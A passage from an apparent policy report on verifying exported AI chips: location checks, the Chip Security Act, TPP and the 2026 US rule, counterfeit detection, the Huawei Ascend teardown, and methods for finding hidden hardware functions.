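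The operator's software sends data about the server and its GPUs to Nvidia's service, and the operator sees the results. Nvidia says customers can use the results to show auditors from BIS, the US export-control agency, which chips they have and where. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia has not said whether BIS will receive data outside those audits. The announcement describes no role for the host government, so Malaysia, for instance, would have to ask the operators or Nvidia for the data, or pass a law requiring them to provide it.

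Nvidia also gave no start date, no list of covered models and no penalty for operators that refuse. The tool can monitor older chips such as the H100, but it doesn't offer attestation for them. Resale leaves another gap, because a condition in Nvidia's contracts would have covered Megaspeed's orders from the Californian supplier Aivres only if Aivres had to impose the same condition on its customers.

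### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress may soon make some form of verification compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on 9 May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga, Bill Foster, John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi introduced a House version six days later. The Act permits several verification mechanisms, despite its reputation as a tracking law. These include on-site audits, company attestations and ping-based checks, and the Commerce Department decides which are acceptable.

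*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026 and compares its deadlines with the original bill's. The dates below assume that the Act becomes law in December 2026.

| Step | Original bill | March 2026 version | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
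| Rule on reporting failed checks to BIS | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | December 2028 |
| Stronger mechanisms may become compulsory | Within 2 years of the assessment | Within 2 years of the assessment | December 2030 |

Under the March version, the Commerce Department may choose whether to require the stronger mechanisms, whereas the original bill required them if the department found them appropriate. The requirement applies to chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, so chips already installed in Malaysia may fall outside it until their owners sell or move them.

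The reporting rule would require BIS to be notified whenever a mechanism still fails, after a reasonable time for repairs, to confirm that a chip has not been diverted. BIS could learn that a data centre in Johor was not responding before the Malaysian government did. The March version also allows the Commerce Department to keep a record of the location and end user of every exported chip. If the department kept this record and shared it with Malaysia, the country would have the list of importers that its trade minister asked for.

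The Chip Security Act was close to passing in early December 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill on 8 December, and AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the bill includes the Act. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reported on 9 December that the bill was going to a House committee that day and then to both chambers for final votes, which Bloomberg expected within days. The negotiators may have changed the deadlines in the March version.

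Much of the argument over the Act has concerned whether the technology is ready. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports that Foster, who designed computer chips in his earlier career as a scientist, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives responded to the technical requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster also said the representatives had put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm his account.

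Nvidia's announcement less than three weeks later makes "infeasible" hard to defend, at least for recent chips and cooperative owners. "Untested" is fairer, because nobody has published a large trial in which owners try to deceive the system. Major design changes usually take two to three years, according to CSIS, so the original 180-day deadline would have been a problem if the Act had required new circuits. A firmware update is much quicker. According to R Street, CSET recommends using firmware because signing in ordinary software is less secure and new hardware cannot help with chips already sold.

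R Street's main objection is that a network connection to the protected part of the chip would give attackers a new way in, and that they could also flood the landmarks with traffic. Supporters reply that a landmark measures only how long a chip takes to answer and has no access to the data the chip is processing. The additional exposure should be small if the server opens the connection itself and the chip only signs a number, as it already does in attestation. The objection is much stronger if outsiders can open connections to the chip. Some buyers also fear that a required mechanism could let the US government switch off their chips, although, according to its text, the Act does not require kill switches.

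### When the host state runs the landmarks

CSET recommends that a trusted third party certified by BIS run the landmarks, to avoid conflicts of interest. A host state could instead run its own landmarks, with some practical advantages. It can order operators to let the landmarks' messages through their firewalls, require them to connect new chips within a fixed period, and put landmarks on the networks the data centres use. It would also receive an alarm without waiting for Nvidia or BIS to share it.

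The host state often has a harder question to answer than the exporter, though. BIS mainly wants to know that a chip is not in China, and a single landmark in Kuala Lumpur can often confirm this. Malaysia's permit rules can apply to a chip leaving for any country, so the government may need to know whether the chip is still in Malaysia. In Johor, timing can't show this, so the agency has to use inspections or cooperate with Singapore. If the two countries compared their registers, they could easily notice a chip that stopped responding in Johor and appeared at a Singaporean data centre.

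The landmarks must stay in place. Suppose the agency installs one inside a data centre to get very short reply times. If the operator moves it to Shenzhen along with the servers, the chips' replies will still reach it within a fraction of a millisecond. The agency should seal any landmark it installs in a data centre and have other landmarks check its location regularly.

If the state ran the landmarks, it would still need Nvidia's certificates to know which chip is responding, and probably Nvidia's firmware to get a quick enough signature. But it could measure the response times itself and would not have to tell Nvidia where the chips are supposed to be.

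A foreign government would also have reason to doubt the results, since a host state that profits from its data centres could falsify the times or leave out chips that did not reply. The two governments could reduce this risk by each running some of the landmarks and signing the raw measurements. The outline describes a way to combine measurements that stays accurate even if some landmarks are dishonest. Landmarks in neighbouring countries would help too. A valid reply to Singapore within 12 milliseconds also rules out China as the chip's location, and Malaysia cannot alter a clock in Singapore.

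The host could keep exact addresses secret and give the exporter only the result for each chip, such as "not in China" or "no reply for 30 days". The exporter would then learn which chips to ask about without being told where the country's data centres are. It would still not learn who was using the chips.

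## Is the chip what the seller says it is?

A seller of AI hardware claims that a part is genuine, that it performs as declared, and that a named company made it in a named place. For recent Nvidia chips, a signed reply from the chip is enough to verify most of the first claim, but it does not show whether someone used the chip heavily for two years before selling it as new. Many parts, including older gaming cards, memory modules and power components, cannot produce a signed reply, so the agency has to examine them physically.

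### Fake, used and rebuilt cards

Most of the publicly documented fakes are consumer graphics cards. Some sellers loaded altered firmware onto old Nvidia chips so that computers would report a newer model. GPU-Z, a free program that identifies graphics cards, gained a check for this trick in 2018. Recent Nvidia cards reject altered firmware, but forgers can still change the hardware. Repairers have opened cards sold as the RTX 4090, a gaming card also used for AI, and found an older processor with false markings, or no processor at all.

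The empty cards are probably left over from another trade. Workshops in China take the processor off an RTX 4090 and solder it to a new board with 48 gigabytes of memory, twice the original amount. The rebuilt card contains a genuine Nvidia chip, but Nvidia did not make or test the card. Used cards are a third problem. In early 2023, repairers in Brazil reported that sellers had painted over the memory chips on cards from cryptocurrency mines to hide heat discoloration.

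Data-centre modules are harder to fake because the manufacturer bonds the GPU and its memory into one package. A dishonest seller would find it easier to pass off a used module as new, or an H100 as the more expensive H200.

Laboratories usually look for counterfeits in four steps, starting with the cheapest. An inspector first compares the part and its papers with a known genuine example, using a microscope to look for wrong lettering, sanded surfaces, scratched contacts and fresh solder. An X-ray image then shows whether the package contains silicon of the right size and whether someone has reworked the joints beneath it. The inspector may have to remove a heavy copper heat sink before taking the X-ray, which can void the warranty.

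The third step is an electrical test. For a simple component, the laboratory measures the current at each pin and compares the readings with those from a genuine part. A GPU has thousands of contacts and only its maker has the full test program, so an agency would test it in a server instead. The server's software can also read the GPU's stored history of memory errors. A long history shows that the GPU is not new, even if it is labeled as new, but an empty history does not prove that it is new.

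Finally, an analyst can open the package and look at the silicon. For most small chips, this means dissolving the plastic with acid. In a large GPU, the circuits face downwards, so the analyst has to detach the silicon or grind through it, which destroys the chip. The figures below are rough planning estimates for one module, and laboratories' prices vary widely.

| Step | Time | Cost | Samples destroyed |
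|---|---|---|---|
| Papers and visual inspection | Under an hour | Staff time and a microscope | None |
| X-ray | About an hour | A few hundred dollars | None |
| Electrical test in a server | Hours to a day | Staff time and a test server | None |
| Opening the package | Several days | Hundreds to thousands of dollars, plus the chip | One |

A random sample of 29 modules will probably reveal a problem that affects 10% of a large delivery. Opening all 29 would destroy about $900,000 worth of hardware, so it makes more sense to run the first three steps on the whole sample and open only one or two modules that look suspicious.

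A ministry can write existing standards into its contract. SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes AS5553 for companies that buy electronic parts, AS6081 for distributors and AS6171 for test laboratories. AS6171 is the most useful because it bases the choice of tests on the risk that a part is counterfeit. IDEA-STD-1010, from an association of independent distributors, covers visual inspection. But these standards grew out of trade in ordinary components, especially for aerospace and defence, so a certified laboratory may never have handled a GPU module. The ministry should ask whether the laboratory has a genuine module for comparison.

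### How to calculate total processing performance

Speed matters to buyers because they pay for it, and to export-control officers because US rules restrict chips above certain speeds. Those rules use total processing performance (TPP). Its definition starts from the multiply-accumulate, the step in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. If a chip can do at most *M* trillion of these steps per second on numbers *b* bits long, then

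TPP = 2 × *M* × *b*

The formula includes the 2 because datasheets count each step as two operations. An officer can therefore multiply the datasheet's figure, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length. If a chip handles several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

The H200 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. But Nvidia's published specifications list 3,958 trillion, because they assume "sparsity", a technique in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero. US rules count only "dense" operations, in which the chip skips nothing. According to a footnote in the H100 datasheet, that chip's figures are half as high without sparsity.

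This is easy to get wrong. The figure 1,979 also appears in the H200's specifications as its 16-bit speed with sparsity. An officer who multiplied that by 16 would get about 31,700 and put the chip in the wrong category. Makers also follow different conventions. Qualcomm (2025) says its speed figures usually refer to dense operations, so halving them would be wrong.

Nvidia's newer B200 can do 4,500 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, or 9,000 trillion 4-bit ones, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B200*. Its TPP is 36,000 at either precision.

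| Chip | Dense 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3,350 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | 20,919 | 6,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 8,000 |
| US limit for case-by-case review | – | under 21,000 | under 6,500 |

All four chips are far above the threshold for US export controls. Since October 2023, a data-centre chip has needed a licence for export to China if its TPP is 4,800 or more. Export Compliance Daily explains that a TPP of 1,600 is enough if the chip's "performance density" is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the silicon in square millimetres, so a laboratory also has to measure the chip's size to check it.

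### The US rule of January 2026

Until January 2026, the US government's default was to refuse licences to send such chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and total memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data can move between a chip and its memory. It often limits how fast a chip can run a large language model, because the chip may have to read billions of stored numbers for each word the model produces.

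The chip model must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule appeared. Total shipments to China and Macau cannot exceed 50% of what US customers have received. The exporter must also show that the sales will not delay American orders.

The change applies only to direct exports from the United States. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) points out that officials still presume they will refuse a licence if the chips come from a third country, or if the customer is a Chinese-owned company in a place such as Singapore. An H200 could therefore get a licence to travel from California to Shenzhen, but one shipped there from Johor almost certainly could not. A Malaysian customs officer who finds H200s bound for China can't assume they are legal because newspapers reported that Washington had allowed them.

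The rule is also one of the first to make independent testing of AI chips a condition of export. A third-party laboratory must review every shipment before it leaves. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the tests there, and have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. It must confirm that the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth, connection speed to other chips and in-package memory do not exceed the values in the licence application. The exporter sends the certificate to the Bureau, which can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason.

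The laboratory may test a representative sample, which it chooses itself. Sampling is sensible because the number of chips can be large. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that US officials approved shipments of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Testing each for 20 minutes would take one engineer nearly 150 years of full-time work. But the rule sets no sample size or test method, so two laboratories could do very different amounts of work for the same certificate.

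Laboratories have probably tested far fewer chips than officials approved. A Commerce Department official told Congress in July 2026 that there had been "very few" shipments, and Nvidia has since said it stopped sending H200s to China.

The testing may serve to raise revenue as well as to ensure accuracy. Most of these chips come from Taiwan, so testing them in the United States means importing them first. The day before the rule took effect, the White House announced a 25% tariff on imported chips in the same performance range, with exemptions for American use. An online essay, *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips*, calls this an "ingenious, but legally dubious" way to collect a share of the sales. A Dutch or Malaysian laboratory could run the same tests.

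The Bureau of Industry and Security announced that the tests would verify "performance and security", but the four quantities the rule lists are all about performance. A foreign buyer should therefore not treat the certificate as evidence that a chip has no hidden functions.

### Measuring speed and memory bandwidth

To measure arithmetic speed, an engineer has the chip multiply two large tables of numbers. Multiplying two square tables with *n* rows each takes about 2*n*³ operations, or about 8.8 trillion if *n* is 16,384. An H200 running at its full 8-bit speed would finish in 4.4 milliseconds. If the chip being tested takes 6 milliseconds, it did about 1,470 trillion operations per second, which corresponds to a TPP of about 11,700.

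A chip can test below its advertised speed even if Nvidia has not exaggerated, because real programs lose time moving data and a chip working at full load may slow down to stay within its power limit. The test data also affects the result. Multiplying a table of zeros takes less power than multiplying one of random numbers, so the chip can keep a higher speed. The engineer should use random numbers, repeat the test until the chip is hot, and report the power and clock frequency along with the result. The engineer can also run a small program that keeps its data inside the processor, so that slow memory does not affect the result. *Investigating the GPU Neural Accelerators on Apple A19/M5* used small test programs of this kind to measure the peak speed of the matrix units in an iPhone.

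To measure memory bandwidth, the engineer copies a block of data much larger than the chip's internal caches and divides the bytes moved by the time taken. Copying 40 gigabytes moves 80, because the chip both reads and writes the data, so an H200 needs at least 16.7 milliseconds at 4,800 gigabytes per second. Counting only the reads would halve the result. The US definition covers all the working memory attached to the chip, inside or outside its package, so on some designs the engineer must test two kinds of memory and add the results.

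The memory test is also the easier way to catch an H100 sold as an H200. The two chips have the same TPP, so an arithmetic test cannot distinguish them, but the H200 has over 40% more memory bandwidth and 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80.

A buyer should compare the results with those from a genuine chip of the same model in a similar server. If the buyer's own H200 reaches 75% of the datasheet speed and a delivered one reaches 74%, the buyer has little reason to complain. If the delivered one reaches 55%, the buyer should check the cooling and power settings before accusing the seller, because either could slow a genuine chip.

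### Firmware limits

A measurement can prove to a buyer that a chip is fast enough, but it is much harder to show an export-control officer that a chip is not too fast. This is because a test gives the speed the chip reached that day with the firmware it had, while TPP is the highest theoretical speed.

The engineer can calculate that maximum from the design. MediaTek's *How Is AI Performance (TOPS) Calculated on Genio Platform?* gives the usual formula, which multiplies the number of multiply-accumulate units by 2 and by the clock frequency. An H200 has 132 active processor blocks, each of which can do 4,096 8-bit multiply-accumulates per clock cycle. Nvidia assumes a clock frequency of 1.83 gigahertz for this work, which gives 1,979 trillion operations per second, the figure in the table.

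Both the number of blocks and the frequency could be higher. The H200's silicon has 144 blocks, but Nvidia disables 12, partly so that it can sell chips with small defects. The chip also does some other work at 1.98 gigahertz. With all 144 blocks running at that frequency, the TPP would be about 18,700, still below the limit of 21,000. The MI325X is much closer to the limit, and raising its clock frequency by 0.4%, about 8 megahertz, would take it over. No ordinary speed test is accurate enough to show whether the chip exceeds the limit, so the laboratory would have to rely on AMD's design data and on whatever prevents the chip from running faster.

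How the maker imposed the limit therefore matters. Software normally cannot undo a limit made by burning out tiny fuses on the silicon, but an update can remove one set in firmware or in the driver. In February 2021 Nvidia sold a gaming card, the RTX 3060, with a limit on how fast it could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. About three weeks later the company released a test version of its driver that accidentally removed the limit.

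A chip's features and speed can depend on its licence. CNAS notes that some chip companies use licences that let them switch off features remotely, and describes a proposed system in which a chip slows down or stops once it has done the amount of work its licence allows. A laboratory that tested such a chip under a restrictive licence would record a low speed, but the owner could make the chip faster the next day by changing the licence.

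The US rule partly addresses this problem by requiring applicants to explain any change in a model's specifications since its launch. A laboratory should also ask for the number of units on the silicon, the highest permitted frequency, and a list of the limits that depend on fuses, firmware or licences. It should record the hash of the firmware it tested. If the chip supports attestation, an inspector can later check whether it is still running the same version.

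### The Ascend teardown

Where a chip was made can determine whether it is legal. Since September 2020, US rules have in effect stopped TSMC from making chips for Huawei, the Chinese technology group. In 2024 many observers believed SMIC, a Chinese foundry, was making Huawei's main AI chip, the Ascend 910B. One article, *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined*, compared photographs of the 910B's silicon with those of the older, TSMC-made Ascend 910. It reported that the 910B had fewer cores and a significantly different layout, and attributed the newer chip to SMIC.

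TechInsights, a Canadian company whose business is taking chips apart, bought a Huawei Atlas 300T A2 accelerator card. It sanded down the processor to analyse it, according to heise online's *Surprise*. Bloomberg's *Huawei Technologies' Latest AI Processors Were Made by TSMC* (2024), citing people familiar with the work, reported that the card contained an Ascend 910B made by TSMC.

Huawei replied that it had not produced any chips through TSMC since the 2020 rules took effect, according to Quartz. TSMC said that it had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020 and that it had told the US Commerce Department about the matter, Tom's Hardware reported in *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC*. Both statements could be literally true if another company had placed the order. TSMC soon stopped shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the silicon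 in the Huawei card, according to TweakTown's *Huawei Ascend 910B AI chip has secret TSMC chip inside*. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

Old stock is a weak explanation. TSMC made the original Ascend 910 legally until the deadline, so a TSMC-made 910 could be old stock. But the 910B is a later design, and Sophgo's order suggests that production was recent.

The think tank CSIS estimated that Huawei used shell companies to obtain up to two million pieces of Ascend silicon from TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts the number above 2.9 million. It also estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were the newer 910C. A 910C contains two pieces of silicon and a 910B one, so the two years' shipments needed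 about two million pieces. On either estimate, TSMC's silicon could have covered nearly all of Huawei's production, although SMIC supplied some of the silicon Huawei used.

The Commerce Department took enforcement action within months. In November 2024 it ordered TSMC to stop sending certain advanced AI chips to Chinese customers. In January 2025 it put Sophgo on the Entity List and issued the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which requires foundries to presume that an unapproved designer's advanced chip is a controlled one. In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more.

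The teardown came too late to stop TSMC from delivering the chips. Specialists later opened a 910C and again found TSMC silicon, along with an older generation of high-bandwidth memory, according to Notebookcheck. Few of the technical details are public. TechInsights (2025) announced only that it had completed its first analyses of the 910C and released them to subscribers. An agency that wants to rely on such a finding should buy the full report or repeat the analysis on another card.

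### What silicon reveals about its foundry

The printing on top of a package is the weakest evidence of origin, because anyone with a laser can change it. Markings on the silicon itself are better evidence. Designers often put a logo, a part number and a year into the metal layers, which a forger cannot alter after manufacture. But these markings identify only the design, and a designer who wants to hide its name can leave them out.

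The layout also points mainly to the designer. An analyst removes the layers one by one, photographs them and compares the arrangement of cores, memory and connections with known chips. Two chips with the same arrangement almost certainly come from the same design. A foundry keeps the layout file for every chip it makes, so it can use this method to match an unidentified chip to one of its customers.

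To identify the foundry, the analyst must examine much smaller features. Each foundry has its own process for building transistors, which affects their spacing, the shape of their cross-section, the materials in each layer and the size of the standard memory cell. The analyst cuts a very thin slice from the chip, measures these features under an electron microscope and compares the measurements with those of chips from known factories. One measurement is rarely enough, and several features together are much more convincing. For example, the smallest memory cell covers 0.027 square micrometres in TSMC's 7-nanometre process and 0.026 in Samsung's, a difference that a small measuring error could hide.

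Such an analysis takes weeks, destroys at least one chip and usually costs tens of thousands of dollars. The result applies only to the chips examined. Huawei used silicon from both TSMC and SMIC under the same product name, so an agency that opens one 910B and finds SMIC silicon cannot conclude that the rest of the delivery came from SMIC. The analysis also cannot show who placed the order. In the Ascend case, investigators needed TSMC's customer records for that.

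### Identifiers from manufacturing variation

No factory can make two chips exactly alike. A physical unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit that turns the differences into an identifier. One common type uses ordinary memory cells. When the power comes on, each cell settles at 0 or 1 before any data is written to it, and small differences between its transistors usually make it settle at the same value each time. The resulting pattern is different for every chip, and the factory cannot choose it.

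A few cells are so evenly balanced that their values change from one start to the next, so the verifier looks for a close match. Suppose a pattern has 1,000 bits. Two readings of the same chip might differ in 60 of them, while readings of two different chips differ in about 500. If the verifier accepts only readings with fewer than 250 differences, a chance match between two chips is practically impossible. Heat and age change some cells, but the gap between 60 and 250 allows for that.

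The pattern proves where a chip came from only if the manufacturer recorded it at the factory. Otherwise, a buyer can read an unknown chip's pattern but has nothing to compare it with, and a counterfeit has a pattern too. A factory list could help the buyer recognise a relabelled chip. It could also expose a chip that a foundry made beyond the order and sold without authorisation, because that chip's pattern would be missing from the list. The buyer then has to trust whoever keeps the list, much as attestation depends on Nvidia's certificates.

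An agency could make its own list on delivery. That would reveal if someone later swapped a chip, but any fakes already in the delivery would be listed as genuine. The agency would also need the maker's help to read the patterns, because a GPU's firmware normally overwrites the memory before an outsider can read its initial state.

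## Can hidden functions in hardware be ruled out?

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, its internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over its H20 chip. Nvidia had designed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules, according to Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025). Citing American AI experts, the regulator alleged that Nvidia's chips contained "mature" technology for tracking them and shutting them down remotely, TRT World (2025) reported. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*.

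Both sides had interests beyond security. Washington had let Nvidia resume H20 sales to China only about two weeks earlier, and some US lawmakers wanted exported chips to carry tracking functions, as Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) noted. The summons was not a finding against Nvidia, and Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) explains that Chinese law does not normally treat a summons as a penalty.

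The regulator could have settled the matter with a single demonstration, such as a recording of an H20 reporting its location to an outside server, or a command that shut one down in front of witnesses. Nvidia had no equally convincing way to prove its denial, because a hidden function can stay inactive until it receives a signal that only its designer knows. Suppose a circuit shuts the chip down when it receives one particular 64-bit number. A tester trying a billion numbers a second would need up to 585 years to find it, and a 128-bit number would make the search infeasible.

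The two sides may also have meant different things by "tracking". Nvidia later announced Fleet Intelligence, software that can estimate a GPU's location, while repeating that its GPUs have no "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors". Both statements can be true because the software was optional. But even if a chip has no shut-off function when it is inspected, whoever can sign new firmware for it could add one later. An agency will learn more by asking narrower questions, such as what data a server sends, who can change its firmware, and whether the silicon matches its design.

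### Monitoring traffic on an isolated network

The cheapest test, which requires only the hardware and a few weeks, is to connect the server to a network the agency controls and record all outgoing traffic. A GPU normally communicates with the outside through its server, so engineers have to monitor the server's network cards and its management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators restart or update the server remotely. They can imitate the outside services that the software normally contacts, move the clock forward to trigger date-dependent functions, and compare each connection with the maker's documentation.

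The Norwegian public transport company Ruter ran a test of this kind in 2025, described in its *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*. Ruter took a new bus from the Chinese maker Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch maker VDL into a mountain, where they had no contact with outside networks. Only the Yutong bus could receive software updates remotely. Yutong also had access to the control system for the battery and power supply over the mobile network, through a Romanian SIM card, so in theory it could have stopped the bus. The cameras were not connected to the internet.

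According to Fortune (2025), Yutong said it encrypts the data and uses it only for maintenance and improvements. ScandAsia's *Oslo transit authority tests cyber risks in Chinese electric buses* points out that the maker already had legitimate access to these systems for maintenance. Ruter had found a capability, but a traffic recording cannot show how a supplier intends to use it. Even so, one test showed the local transport company which connection it needed to control.

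Network monitoring misses any function that sends nothing during the test. It can also miss data hidden in permitted traffic, because engineers can see an encrypted message's destination and length but cannot read it. A built-in radio would bypass the network, although a shielded room with a radio receiver would help to find one. A function that stops the chip on a certain date, or makes it return wrong results, needs no connection.

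### Reading the firmware

Firmware analysis can reveal functions that never ran during the test. An analyst copies the firmware from the device or an update file, translates the machine code into a more readable form, and looks for undocumented commands, fixed passwords and code that contacts outside addresses. The agency needs an unencrypted copy and specialists who know the processor. This is a serious obstacle for Nvidia's chips, because outsiders cannot study the code inside the GPU.

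If the agency does get a readable copy of the firmware, it can analyse that copy once and rely on attestation for the other chips. It has to analyse each new version, or at least the parts that changed.

Analysts also have trouble telling a backdoor from a mistake. If a program doesn't check the length of a message, an attacker may be able to take over the device, whether the programmer forgot the check or left it out on purpose. British analysts examined the software on one board of a Huawei 4G base station and found that more than 600 calls to memory-copying functions, about 11% of the total, used unsafe versions, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's 2019 report. Any of these calls might have been an entry point, but their number suggested poor engineering.

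Firmware analysis does not cover functions that the designer built into the circuits. It may also miss the first code a chip runs when it starts, which makers often store permanently in the silicon.

### Rebuilding the software from source

Source code, the text that programmers write, is much easier to search than machine code. But a supplier could show the agency clean source code and ship different software. To rule this out, the agency compiles the source itself and compares the result with the software on the delivered machines. Reproducible Builds (2019), a project that promotes this method for free software, explains that if the same source always produces identical results, several independent parties can compile it and agree on whether anyone tampered with the published version.

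To rebuild the supplier's code and compare the results, the agency needs the complete source, the same compiler and settings as the supplier, and the supplier's cooperation. Even honest builds often differ, for example because a compiler inserts the date or processes files in a different order. A perfect match still proves only that the agency has the right source code. Reviewers may overlook a hidden function in millions of lines, and a compromised compiler could insert the same function into both builds.

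Britain has the longest public record of a state examining a foreign supplier in this way. In November 2010, under an arrangement with the British government, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury to examine the equipment it sold to British telecoms operators. Huawei owned the centre and paid for it through a budget agreed each year. But Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) approved the work programme, and permanent staff needed the same clearance as members of the intelligence services. The centre had 39 staff at the end of 2020, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021).

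The government set up the Oversight Board in 2014, with the head of the NCSC as chair and a Huawei executive as deputy. The accounting firm Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence every year. For 2020, it found that Huawei had delivered hardware late for six of nine requests. The board accepted that this had not harmed the work but objected more strongly to a contractual matter that had in practice limited the NCSC's choice of which products to examine.

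The centre first tried to match source code to shipped software in 2011. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *annual report 2020* (2020) explains that the attempt failed because staff at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the code for the features that British operators had bought. Huawei appears to have supplied the full code only since 2017.

Having the full code did not solve the problem. The 2019 report describes computers that still contained files from earlier builds, compilers that produced different results from the same source, and components with the same version number but different contents. One version of the 4G base station's software contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four versions. By then the centre had achieved a repeatable build for one broadband product, but no British operator could use that version because it did not work with the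 rest of their networks.

By the end of 2019 the centre had verified eight builds. The NCSC doubted that this would last, because Huawei treated each one as a special project for Britain instead of a normal part of its work. The centre also had to analyse each of the five versions of Huawei's 5G base station that Britain's four operators used that year.

The board's confidence fell as the centre learned more. In 2016 the board reported that the centre had provided assurance that any risks to national security were "sufficiently mitigated" (HCSEC Oversight Board's *2016 Annual Report* (2016)). Two years later the board could provide "only limited assurance", according to Computing's *Government report warns of security risks posed by Huawei hardware*. It had not announced the discovery of a backdoor, but the centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to operators in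 2018 alone, and attackers of any nationality could have exploited some of them. The NCSC said it did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects.

The board vouched for the centre's skill and independence, and said that Britain understood the defects in its installed equipment fairly well. But it could not confirm that all the installed software matched the source code the centre had examined, and it expected new products to be harder to assess. US sanctions added to the difficulty by forcing Huawei to replace American components, which gave the centre more hardware to analyse. In July 2020 the NCSC advised operators to stop buying certain Huawei products because it might be unable to provide enough assurance about them, and the government decided to remove Huawei's equipment from British 5G networks by 2027.

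A mid-sized state would probably get less access from Nvidia than Britain got from Huawei, which agreed to the centre because it wanted to keep several large customers. A ministry that buys a few thousand GPUs has little to offer Nvidia in exchange for their source code. It can start with the software that Nvidia already publishes, such as part of the driver, and compile its own copy.

### Measuring power and radiation

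A hidden circuit uses some power, gives off some electromagnetic radiation and may slow the signals around it. These are side channels, physical effects that reveal something about what a chip is doing. An engineer runs the same program many times on a trusted reference chip and on the chip under test, averages the readings of these effects and looks for a difference. The agency needs a working chip and sensors close to it, but no source code or design files.

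The difference can be extremely small. An H100 has about 80 billion transistors and can draw 700 watts. A hidden circuit of 1,000 transistors that used an average share of that power would add about 9 millionths of a watt. Repeating the measurement reduces random noise, but it does not remove the far larger manufacturing differences between two genuine chips. A small probe directly over one part of the chip gives a better signal because it picks up less from the other parts, but the engineer then has to scan the whole surface. A circuit that is waiting for its trigger may use almost no power at all.

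The agency also needs a reference chip without the hidden function. If a factory altered only some chips, the agency could measure several and then take a few apart to confirm that they lack it. But if the designer put the function into every chip, the reference chip has it too, and its readings match the others. Side-channel measurements on H20s would therefore have been of little use to the Chinese regulator, which accused the designer.

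### Comparing a chip with its design files

Engineers can also photograph the circuits and compare them with the designer's layout file. This can reveal a hardware trojan (a malicious change to the circuits), even one that has never been active. The process usually destroys the chip and requires the layout file, which chip companies guard closely.

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested the method on four real chips with feature sizes from 90 to 28 nanometres. The "red team" could not alter the finished chips, so it changed the layout files instead. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, this created the same kind of mismatch between chip and plan as sabotage at a factory would. In each file, the red team made 10 changes to the standard cells, the small blocks of transistors that perform one logical operation. Four changes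 made the chip appear to have an extra cell, and six made one cell appear to have replaced another.

The "blue team" did not know where the changes were. It milled and etched each chip from the back until the lowest layer was visible, took thousands of images with an electron microscope, joined them and aligned them with the layout. One algorithm looked for contacts where the layout showed only filler. Another compared each cell with a typical cell of the same declared type.

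| Chip generation | Cells examined | Changes found | False alarms | Imaging and computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | about 36 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | about 26 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | about 58 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | about 40 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells. The three it missed were all replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. It also raised 517 false alarms, 161 of them caused by dust or debris, so about 7% of its alarms were correct. That many false alarms is acceptable here because an analyst who spent a minute on each of the 554 flagged cells would finish in just over nine hours.

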